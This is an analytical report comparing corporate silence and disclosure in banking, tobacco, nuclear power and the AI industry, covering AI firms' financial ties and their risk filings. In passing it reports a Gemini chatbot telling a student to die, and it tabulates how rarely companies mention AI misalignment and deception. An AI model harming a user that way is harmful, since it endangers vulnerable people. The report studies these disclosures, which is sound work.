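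The eight largest banks tried again in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. They announced that they had used the Fed's discount window and would make it part of their emergency plans, and JPMorgan's finance chief said she wanted to "break the stigma". On the busiest day, 165 banks had loans from the window, compared with an average of about one before the pandemic. But that month the Fed also cut the window's rate to 0.25 percent, dropped the penalty and stopped publishing lending by region, so the banks' announcement may have made little difference.

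Banks remained reluctant to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window after the global financial crisis. In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) studied banks that paid more for overnight loans from other institutions than the window would have charged. They found clear evidence of stigma between 2014 and 2024, especially at smaller banks. It reappeared eight months before several American banks failed in spring 2023, and had hardly faded a year later. Over the ten years, these banks would have saved about 10 percent of the interest on those loans by using the window.

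Investors may also have misread what it meant for a bank to borrow from the discount window. Banks that paid extra to avoid the window were more than three times as likely to fail, while banks that used it were less likely to fail than a typical bank. This doesn't show that avoiding the window caused the failures, because banks became more afraid of using it as their finances weakened.

Armantier and Holt (2024), in *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, looked for remedies in laboratory experiments. Kitco's *NY Fed report warns discount window stigma may never go away* (2024) reported that they advised protecting a newer lending facility before it becomes stigmatized. The Fed could require banks to borrow from it at random times, whether or not they needed money, so that a loan would reveal nothing about the borrower.

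### Stress tests

The auctions lent money without revealing which banks were sound. In early 2009 US regulators took the opposite approach and examined the 19 largest banking groups, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the system. They gave every bank the same two scenarios for the next two years, one in line with ordinary forecasts and a worse one in which unemployment rose above 10 percent. Each bank estimated its losses, and more than 150 supervisors and economists challenged the estimates and compared them across banks.

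The regulators published the results for each bank on 7 May. In the worse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in total. Nine had enough capital to survive this and keep lending, and the other ten were short by about $75 billion. Wells Fargo, whose chairman, Richard Kovacevich, had called the tests "asinine", needed $13.7 billion, and Bank of America accounted for almost half of the shortfall.

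No run followed the tests. Within days Wells Fargo had sold more than $8 billion of new shares, and other banks soon raised money too. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital that a bank couldn't raise privately, and of the ten that fell short, only GMAC, a car-loan company, needed that money to cover its shortfall. Researchers at the New York Fed later found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but learned the size of the shortfalls from the tests.

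The promise of capital probably made disclosure safe. Unlike the two weak banks in the ten-bank example, a weak bank in 2009 didn't have to fail once regulators exposed it. It is hard to say how much good the disclosure itself did, because the support arrived at the same time and bank shares had already begun to recover in March.

European regulators had money problems of their own and moved more slowly. *Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions* (Bischof and Daske, 2012) describes how regulators tested 22 banks in 2009, announced that all had passed, and published neither the banks' names nor their results. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and published each result. Seven failed. The two largest Irish banks passed, but within months Ireland needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks.

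Critics called the tests lax, so in July 2011 the regulators also published what each of 90 banks had lent to particular governments, businesses and households. Investors who distrusted the official scenario could now apply a harsher one to these figures. The figures remained useful even though the regulators' pass marks were unreliable. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed that test too, and needed a rescue in October.

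Bischof and Daske then coded reports, investor presentations and conference calls from 2009 to 2011 to see whether the tests changed what banks disclosed voluntarily. After each test, the banks in it became more likely than financial firms outside the tests to start publishing the items that regulators had just revealed. After regulators published banks' indirect exposure to government debt through derivatives in December 2011, for example, those banks started to include it in their next reports. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices also narrowed for shares of the more open banks, which usually means that investors worry less about trading with someone who knows more.

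Once a bank's holdings are public, it has less reason to keep quiet about them later, and it attracts attention if it stops publishing. A single compulsory disclosure may therefore be enough to break a habit of silence. The banks with the worst results cut their lending to troubled governments the most. Bischof and Daske can't say how much of the reduction came from publicity, because regulators were also pressing those banks.

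### When reporting changes conduct

Stress tests forced banks to reveal losses they had suffered or might soon suffer. Reporting rules can also lead companies to cause less harm, even when the information is already public.

In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed British companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Emissions from individual power stations and factories were already on a public European register, but an investor who wanted a company's total had to find out which sites it owned and add up their emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, did this for British companies and for similar companies elsewhere in Europe. After the rule took effect, the British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others,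 with no clear change in their profit margins.

More than two-thirds of these British companies had already been reporting emissions voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, an international project with no binding standards. The new rule probably made the companies easier to compare and made it harder for them to choose flattering figures. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put the reduction under the same law at about 16 percent. The smaller estimate by Downar and colleagues is probably safer to rely on, because they used verified figures from each site, whereas Jouvenot and Krueger used companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates. However, it covers only European sites, and the law introduced other reporting duties that might also have influenced companies.

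American mines are a similar case. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed mining companies to include their injuries and safety citations in their reports to investors, although the mine safety regulator already published this information on its website. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study in which Hans Christensen and colleagues compared the affected mines with mines whose owners did not have to report. Citations fell by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent.

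Investors seem to have noticed the new reports. A company must promptly file one when an inspector finds an imminent danger, and mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as they did when the warning appeared only on the regulator's website. Local newspapers and unions could also put pressure on a company because injuries, unlike emissions, hurt particular workers in particular places. Under the rule, no company had to start reporting before the others, and none could quietly stop.

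Rules about warnings have been less successful. In October 2011 the SEC advised companies on how to describe the risk of cyberattacks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that before the guidance, companies that warned of attacks went on to suffer more of them, so the warnings gave investors useful information. After the guidance, the link was no longer statistically significant.

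Warnings about hackers probably became less informative because companies began to issue them whether or not they faced much danger. If only the 20 most exposed companies in a hundred issue one, an investor learns which companies are most at risk, but if all hundred do, the warning is worthless to the investor, although every company has acknowledged the hazard. Lawyers have good reason to favour such statements, which protect a company from the complaint that it said nothing without committing it to anything.

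The warnings were still somewhat informative after the guidance. Li and colleagues found that longer ones were still associated with more incidents. Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022), in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, studied how companies changed their statements after a breach and concluded that the statements are informative. But a breach gives a company something definite to describe. The emissions and mining rules required figures that outsiders could check and compare, so a company couldn't comply by describing what might happen.

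### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators caught it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. This happened because the industry had no reliable way for one plant to learn from another's mistakes, not because anyone had conspired to hide the problem.

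The Three Mile Island accident harmed every company that owned a reactor. Regulators stopped issuing new licences for a time, and the public blamed nuclear power as a whole rather than one company in Pennsylvania. Executives concluded that their companies might not survive another accident, even one at a competitor's plant. In December 1979 they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

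The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each nuclear plant roughly every two years to watch people work. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. They discuss their findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives of all the companies learn how each plant has done, so an executive with a poor grade has to face the others, whose businesses he is endangering.

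Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment. The companies insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they own, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if a serious accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees shows that peer pressure took years to work. His best example is Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner ignored INPO's criticism for much of the 1980s. In March 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that its top managers were to blame, and the company's chairman and president left.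 Rees stresses that INPO could be persuasive partly because the Commission had the power to close plants, which INPO lacked.

A shared fate led nuclear operators to candour but kept the cigarette companies quiet, partly because the two hazards hurt different people. Smokers and their families bore most of the harm from cigarettes, and an admission would have made the companies pay for some of it. A nuclear accident would have ruined the plant's owner and badly hurt the other operators, so each operator gained when another admitted a problem and fixed it. A badly run plant can also improve, and in Bénabou's model bad news is easier to face while people can still do something about it.

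Limited competition also made it easier for plant operators to admit problems. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could admit a weakness to another company without losing customers to it. Cigarette makers and banks, by contrast, competed for the same customers or lenders. Operators also disclosed problems only to people with the same stake in the outcome, who had good reason not to leak them.

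The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the US nuclear industry inspects its own plants, keeps its reports and grades confidential. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to see reports that INPO had shared with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission could withhold them. INPO argued that plant staff would stop speaking freely if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, given how the fear of lawsuits affected research at the tobacco companies. But people who live beside a plant have a strong interest in its grade, and because they can't see it, they have to trust that the industry grades itself strictly.

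The record partly supports both sides. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American plants during the 1980s, though the government also tightened its rules in those years, and no American reactor has melted since. But in 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's owner had put off an inspection, and neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage in years of visits. If the reports had been public, an outside engineer might have asked about the warning signs earlier, but the reports might also have contained less.

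Companies that oversee one another may also share an interest in hiding a hazard from the public. Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) needed one another to be safe, but they also needed the public to believe that nuclear power was safe, and private inspections served both purposes. INPO is easier to defend because a public regulator with its own inspectors worked alongside it. A similar group of cigarette companies, without a regulator, would have looked much like the tobacco industry's research committees.

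### Conditions for silence and candour

These cases differ from one another in many ways at once, so the evidence can't show how much each condition matters on its own.

| Condition | Silence tends to last when | Candour is more likely when | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of the first speaker | Every member earns a lot from the silence | One member earns little from it, and outsiders reward the first to speak | Philip Morris; Liggett; cartel leniency |
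| What speaking reveals | Only weak members have a reason to speak, or strong ones explain that they are only demonstrating | Everyone speaks or acts on the same day, under the same rules | Discount window; auctions and stress tests |
| Fate of a weak member | Exposure destroys it and hurts its neighbours | It can get money or help to recover | Banks in 2007; US banks in 2009 |
| Who bears the hazard | Mostly customers or the public | Mostly the members themselves, while they can still prevent it | Tobacco and climate; nuclear power |
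| Who hears the admission | Rivals, nervous lenders or plaintiffs | Peers who gain if the problem gets fixed | Barclays; nuclear operators |
| What members must report | General warnings that cost nothing | Figures that outsiders can check and compare | Cyberattack warnings; emissions and mine injuries |
| Power behind the rules | Members can leave or ignore them freely | An insurer or regulator can punish those who do | Global Climate Coalition; nuclear operators |

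## How AI developers, investors and suppliers depend on each other

The AI industry faces two shared hazards, one financial and one physical. Technology companies are spending enormous sums on chips and data centres. If customers don't pay enough for AI to cover the cost, companies that have lent to, invested in and supplied one another could fail together. A powerful model could also cause a catastrophe, or help someone cause one, for example with a biological weapon. Governments and the public might then turn on every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), just as the Three Mile Island accident hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong.

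Investors and lenders would bear most of the losses from a financial crash, while a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people with no stake in the industry. If the nuclear and tobacco cases are a guide, companies will be more candid about the financial hazard than about the risk of catastrophe.

Either hazard could cause the other. Suppose a government shuts down a developer's best model after an accident. The developer loses revenue but still owes its suppliers for computing power. If it then misses the rent on a data centre, a chip maker that guaranteed the rent has to pay, just as its own sales are falling. A developer with large fixed bills also has a reason to release a model before it finishes testing, which makes an accident more likely.

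### Who pays whom

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is at the centre of the network. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. It also invests in its customers. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said it had put nearly $50 billion into frontier developers. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the nine months to 25 October, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares of all kinds, almost 12 times as much as in the same months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*).

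The table lists some of the largest promises. Nvidia disclosed its own promises. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives Anthropic's minimum payments, and the investment firm inter.capital gives the terms of Anthropic's SpaceX deal.

| Who has promised | To whom | What | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | SB Energy, a data-centre builder | Part of OpenAI's rent and power bills, if OpenAI defaults | Up to $105 billion |
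| Nvidia | Small cloud companies that buy its chips | To rent capacity they can't sell | $32 billion |
| Anthropic | Google | Minimum payments for computing | $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Minimum payments for computing | $110.0 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Minimum payments for computing | $44.9 billion |
| Anthropic | SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, xAI | Computing, with 90 days' notice to leave on either side | Up to $45 billion |

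SB Energy is building a huge data centre in Pike County, Ohio, which it will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. In return for a guarantee, the site will use almost exclusively Nvidia hardware. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose other shareholders include the Japanese group SoftBank and OpenAI itself. OpenAI therefore owns part of its landlord, and Nvidia owns part of both companies. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia originally planned to support OpenAI with $250 billion.

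Google and Amazon are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and rivals. The State of AI, an industry website, puts Google's stake at about 14 percent. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion, which would make the stake worth about $135 billion. Google therefore gains if Anthropic does well, even when Claude takes customers from Google's own models.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds up everything Anthropic has agreed to spend on infrastructure, some of it as late as 2045. Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion. The remaining $681.6 billion equals about ten years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17 billion, according to its share-sale filing. The commitments look less reckless given that revenue was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025,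 and that Anthropic owes the three cloud providers their minimum payments only as they deliver the capacity.

Lenders' exposure is harder to measure. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the school, estimates that investors hold $520 billion of bonds from the five biggest cloud companies. He adds about $250 billion of loans to particular data centres, $200 billion of private credit (loans from investment funds), $60 billion of asset-backed securities and $35 billion of loans secured on chips and other equipment. The total is a little over $1 trillion, if none of these categories overlap.

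### One dollar's round trip

In circular financing, a company gives money to a customer, which spends it on the company's products. Suppose Nvidia buys $100 of shares in a developer, which spends the whole $100 on Nvidia chips. Making its products takes up about 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so the chips cost it about $25. Nvidia now has about $25 less cash and owns shares that cost $100, and its accounts show a $100 sale and a gross profit of about $75. If the developer fails and the shares become worthless, Nvidia writes off $100, but it has lost about $25 overall.

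The true cost is higher when chips are scarce, as Kress says they are, because Nvidia could have sold them to another buyer for $100 in cash.

The sale can also have an outsized effect on Nvidia's share price. In November investors valued Nvidia at $3.7 trillion, about 14 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. The $100 sale adds roughly $60 to profit after tax. If investors expected the sale to recur every year without Nvidia's help, they would add more than $800 to their valuation of the company, then remove it when they learned otherwise.

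Lending to customers is often healthy. Car makers do it, and their customers repay them from wages earned elsewhere. In AI, the equivalent of those wages is money from the people and businesses that use the models. If a developer spends 100 a year on computing and its users pay 120, a supplier's investment only covers the wait between building and selling. If users pay 40 and investors provide the other 60 every year, the supplier's sales are two and a half times the real demand.

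Anthropic looks more like the first case. Its quarterly revenue now exceeds its computing costs, according to Parekh (2026), who writes an AI newsletter and used to work at Goldman Sachs. But those costs are much smaller than the ones it has promised to pay in the future.

Kress raised the charge of circular financing herself in August and rejected it. She expected Nvidia's total revenue to grow by about 70 percent in the next fiscal year, with roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business coming from developers that rely on its financial support. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) interprets the forecast as an answer to the critics. If the forecast is right, Nvidia's revenue would still grow by more than a quarter without any sales to those developers, so Nvidia isn't creating most of its own demand.

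The true dependence is probably greater than a quarter, because the big cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips partly to serve the same developers. In its filing for the three months to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) estimated that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

Kress also argued that Nvidia's risk is limited because it can move chips from a failed customer to another. That works if other developers are still short of computing, but works badly if they all cut back together, which is the hazard that worries the critics.

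Rising share prices have also made suppliers' and investors' accounts look better. Nvidia gained $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the first half of its fiscal year, mostly on shares it had not sold. This was about a sixth of its pre-tax profit. In the next quarter it gained only $1.8 billion. One investor raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A supplier that reports such gains would have to reverse them if it publicly called its customers overvalued.

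### A hazard that people discuss

The financial hazard is publicly known, unlike the subprime exposures of 2007. In October 2025 the Bank of England's financial stability committee warned that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased, and pointed to the high valuations of AI companies. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slowdown would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

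Other analysts are less worried about these ties. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) quotes Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING, who sees no systemic risk from them because companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are financially strong. Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring, worries more about interest rates. Most AI profits are years away, and higher rates make distant profits worth less today.

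In Hepp's scenario of a severe fall, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, but lenders lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, about 6 to 13 percent of the debt he counted. A company can still pay its rent after its share price falls. The first losses would land mainly on private-credit funds, and through them on pension plans, endowments and insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks mostly hold safer claims. Hepp presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the resale price of used chips, which nobody knows yet.

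Technology and chip shares fell sharply in late July, which DW linked to investors' doubts that profits would justify spending on data centres. Nvidia's market value fell by about a fifth, from $4.6 trillion in early August to $3.7 trillion on 18 November. Nvidia had still paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

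### Who still avoids the subject

People who finance AI seem less willing to discuss the risks in front of their peers. At a conference on AI funding in spring 2026, a journalist from The Information asked a panel of financiers what doubts they had about the market and "got near silence". Martin Fichtner of Temasek, a Singaporean state investment fund, eventually said he was watching whether demand growth would keep accelerating. Jim Prusko of the investment firm Magnetar then mentioned regulation and a possible backlash against data centres.

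This looks like Granovetter's threshold model, with one panellist's answer making it easier for the next to speak, though they may just have needed a moment to think. Their answers were also general. Magnetar is a big backer of CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, but Prusko named a threat to American AI as a whole.

Nvidia and the cloud companies have less reason to discuss the physical hazard than the financial one. They sell to most developers, so a warning about any developer would offend a customer, and investors don't usually ask about physical harm. When Nvidia announced the Ohio project, it listed many things that could go wrong, from manufacturing defects to new regulations, but not harm from the models that would run there. This omission is weak evidence, because such lists cover only threats to the company's own results and lawyers reuse them.

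### How the network compares with earlier cases

Trouble at one company can have large effects on others. The Information reported in the spring that a story about OpenAI's missed targets had driven down the shares of CoreWeave and Oracle, a cloud company. Both had bet heavily on OpenAI's success. Trouble also spreads between firms that do no business with each other. If several developers stopped paying at the same time, lenders would have to sell many chips at once, and every loan secured on chips would look riskier.

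The parties have few ways out of these arrangements, and the terms vary widely. Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX in 90 days, but it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total whether or not it uses their computing capacity. Shareholders in listed companies can sell in seconds, but the pension funds behind private loans usually can't.

Some of the debt is well hidden. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, so the debt doesn't appear on Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall. Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI collapsed, which would hurt Broadcom too. Hepp compares this with the bond insurers of 2008, and AIG made the same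 kind of promise when it insured mortgage securities.

Hepp also points out that a developer's contract to buy computing is a backlog of orders to the cloud company, proof of future income to the cloud company's lender, and a bill to the developer. An investor with stakes in all three companies may think the holdings are diversified, although they all depend on the developer paying.

Companies have reason to fear being the first to admit a problem, but probably less than banks did in 2007. A developer that admitted to weak demand would hurt the suppliers that finance it, and could expect worse terms next time. But lenders to AI projects mostly don't rely on short-term funding, so they can't face the kind of run that brought down Bear Stearns. This makes it safer to admit problems, but also easier to keep quiet about them. Private loans rarely trade, lenders revalue them only occasionally,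 and a struggling project can renegotiate in private, so Hepp expects losses to appear gradually.

Banks also depend on the network for fees. Parekh reports that Goldman Sachs had the leading role in the planned listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Morgan Stanley and twenty other banks were working on Anthropic's. Goldman also advised SB Energy on the Ohio deal, while Morgan Stanley advised Nvidia. Both banks employ analysts who publish opinions on Nvidia's shares. American rules separate these analysts from the bankers who earn the fees, which is a better safeguard than magazine editors had when they ran cigarette advertisements. A researcher could check how well the separation works by comparing the analysts' forecasts with those from firms that earn no fees from AI deals.

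### What each mechanism predicts

Each explanation of silence in the earlier cases predicts something different for the AI industry:

| Mechanism | Developers | Suppliers that invest | Lenders and banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective denial | Those with long, fixed contracts stay the most optimistic | They keep buying customers' shares after demand weakens | They overestimate what used chips will fetch |
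| Pluralistic ignorance | Staff underestimate how many colleagues are worried | Managers assume that everyone else believes the forecasts | Doubts come out in private, or after one person speaks |
| Strategic silence | They warn about AI in general but say little about their own failures | They publish the totals the law requires but little about particular customers | They disclose losses in a cluster, after bad public news |
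| Silence agreement | Joint bodies agree on what members will say, and rivals don't test each other's models | Contracts stop customers from revealing problems | They buy each other's loans to keep up the appearance of demand |

In Bénabou's model, denial spreads when other people's optimism makes your own position worse. If the industry builds too many data centres, the price of computing falls, which hurts anyone who owns chips or has promised to pay a fixed price. A developer that is free to switch suppliers benefits. Stubborn optimism should therefore be most common among chip owners, their lenders and developers locked into long contracts.

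Bénabou's model is more worrying when applied to the physical hazard. One careful developer can't prevent a catastrophe if its rivals are careless, so its fate depends largely on them. Their carelessness makes the danger more frightening to think about, which in the model makes it more tempting to deny. Developers' staff might then convince themselves that the risk is small, even though they would take it seriously if only their own company could cause it.

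Researchers have tested what Wall Street managers believed about the housing market by looking at how they traded their own houses. When AI developers list their shares, researchers could run a similar test by checking whether staff who say they expect enormous profits keep theirs. This test would be cruder, because people with most of their wealth in one company have good reasons to sell regardless of what they believe.

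Pluralistic ignorance is a poor explanation for silence about the financial hazard, since newspapers often discuss it. It could matter more inside an AI developer, where an engineer can't easily tell whether quiet colleagues share her worries about a model. Nothing like Wakeham's memo at Philip Morris has become public to suggest that the AI industry has an agreement to stay silent. Suppliers and developers depend on each other so closely that they might stay silent without one.

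### Where the comparison breaks down

Some developers gain by talking about danger. A cigarette company that admitted its product caused cancer gave smokers a reason to stop, but a developer that warns about powerful AI implies that its own product is powerful. Such warnings can also attract cautious customers. The State of AI suggests that Anthropic's legal structure, which lets its safety mission override profit, may reassure buyers who want a stable supplier.

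This dependence affects the kind of warning developers give more than the number. Suppose a general warning about AI costs each developer 2 through stricter regulation but earns the speaker 5 in trust and new business, for a net gain of 3. If the warning also reveals that the speaker's own model nearly caused a disaster, the speaker may lose another 10 and end up 7 worse off. Such a company will warn about AI often and sincerely but keep quiet about what happened in its own laboratory. Counting warnings would therefore make the industry look more candid than it is.

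The financial disclosures are also better than in 2007, when Citigroup left out more than $40 billion of subprime exposure. Nvidia published the most it could owe under its guarantees within weeks of signing them. But readers can't judge how likely Nvidia is to pay without knowing OpenAI's finances, and OpenAI hasn't yet published the detailed accounts that a stock market listing requires.

A financial crash needn't mean that AI had failed. Hepp notes that the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s became indispensable, although many of the companies that first financed them collapsed. An executive can be right about the technology but wrong about the debt, so it is easy to answer a question about the debt by expressing confidence in the technology.

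The physical hazard differs most from the earlier cases because nobody has yet measured it. By the 1960s, tobacco companies could read studies of people who had already died. AI developers must estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and informed people with nothing at stake disagree widely about it. A developer that gives a low estimate may therefore be wrong without being in denial. The results of its own tests, however, are facts, like the subprime holdings recorded in Citigroup's files.

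## What AI companies and their backers have admitted and left unsaid

Companies that build or fund AI publish many statements about its risks, some general and some specific. Researchers have begun to count them, mostly in the documents of publicly traded companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from these counts, but Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 that fills part of the gap.

### Risks that large companies leave out

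*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count of the AI risks that companies acknowledge. It covers the 100 companies with the highest market value in December 2025 and another 100 picked at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for 24 kinds of AI risk. They credited a company for any statement that a risk existed or mattered, even if the company described no response.

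An estimated 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Among the top 100, the figure was 32 percent.

Some of this silence is probably innocent. Top-100 companies in mining, construction and general manufacturing, a group that includes Saudi Aramco and Nestlé, acknowledged 0.6 risks on average. Those in information and software acknowledged 7.1. An oil company may have little to say about AI, so it is more useful to look at which risks companies mention:

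| Risk | Top 100 companies | Top 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing to build AI at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these figures with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts expected dangerous capabilities, racing and concentrated power to be among the causes of the most severe harm by 2030, but hardly any company mentioned them. Overall, companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts thought most severe than other risks in their documents.

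Thirteen of the top 100 develop general-purpose models, among them Meta, Alibaba and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Eleven of the 13 (85 percent) acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment. One more company would have raised the second figure to 23 percent, but one or two firms can't account for the gap.

Saeri and colleagues chose companies by market value, so they left out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, none of which was publicly traded. The result describes big technology companies that also build models, not specialist AI developers. Adding Anthropic alone would have made the result three out of 14.

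The researchers may also have overlooked some statements. They invited 173 companies to correct the record, and only 16 replied. Their institute at MIT receives money from some of the companies they studied. Saeri and colleagues say that these funders had no influence. Such funding would normally make researchers gentler, so their unflattering results are easier to trust.

### What companies tell American investors

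Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in an annual report and can face lawsuits or penalties if they mislead investors. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

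The researchers then closely read the 2024 reports of 50 companies. The 50 included the ten largest US technology companies, among them Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. These ten wrote an average of 17 sentences each about legal risks from AI, 11 about competition and 8 about harms to society. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, job losses caused by AI or its environmental costs.

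The technology companies also tended to blame harm on other people, such as customers who misuse a model, rather than on how they had built it. They usually described any faults in their own systems in general or hypothetical terms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from being more specific.

### Accidents that never reach the filings

A better test is whether companies had warned of the harms that later happened. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. For 1,901 of these incidents, they could compare what the company that provided or used the system told the SEC beforehand with what it said in its next report. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did most of the classification, and one of them agreed closely with a human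 reader on a sample of 100 incidents.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm Alphabet had already warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not warn about that kind of harm in its filings, before or afterwards.

In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company didn't disclose that type of risk before or after. In 845 cases the company had warned of the risk beforehand and kept the warning, and in 99 it added a warning afterwards. Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases. Of the 845 existing warnings, 45 percent stayed exactly the same after the incident, and 44 percent changed without adding anything about that kind of risk.

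But the share of incidents that companies never disclosed in any form fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of many different risks rose together after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that companies responded to a common shock rather than to any single law.

Perhaps companies now simply list every risk that a lawyer can think of. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by shuffling the types of harm at random among each company's incidents in the same year. If warnings had nothing to do with the harms that followed, companies would have warned in advance of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of harms to society. The real figures were 62 percent and 1 percent, and the same gap appears at individual companies:

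| Company | System failures it had warned of | Harms to society it had warned of |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 66% | 0% |
| Meta | 61% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% |
| All companies | 62% | 1% |

Amazon had warned little about system failures, such as false answers, breakdowns and security holes, or about harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance, damage to news sources and concentrated power. It had already disclosed the type of risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents.

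Disclosure law explains much of what companies leave unsaid. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an accident that hurts the public but costs the company nothing may not qualify. At a company as big as Amazon, even an accident that costs money may be too small to matter to investors. Leaving out such harms therefore doesn't show that a company hid anything or broke the law.

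American filings also miss most incidents. More than 6,700 of the 9,001 involved no company that reports to the SEC. OpenAI accounted for more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale. The prospectus had to cover many subjects that a private company can avoid. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of its 335 pages were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Length is a crude measure, but Anthropic also wrote about subjects that other companies leave out.

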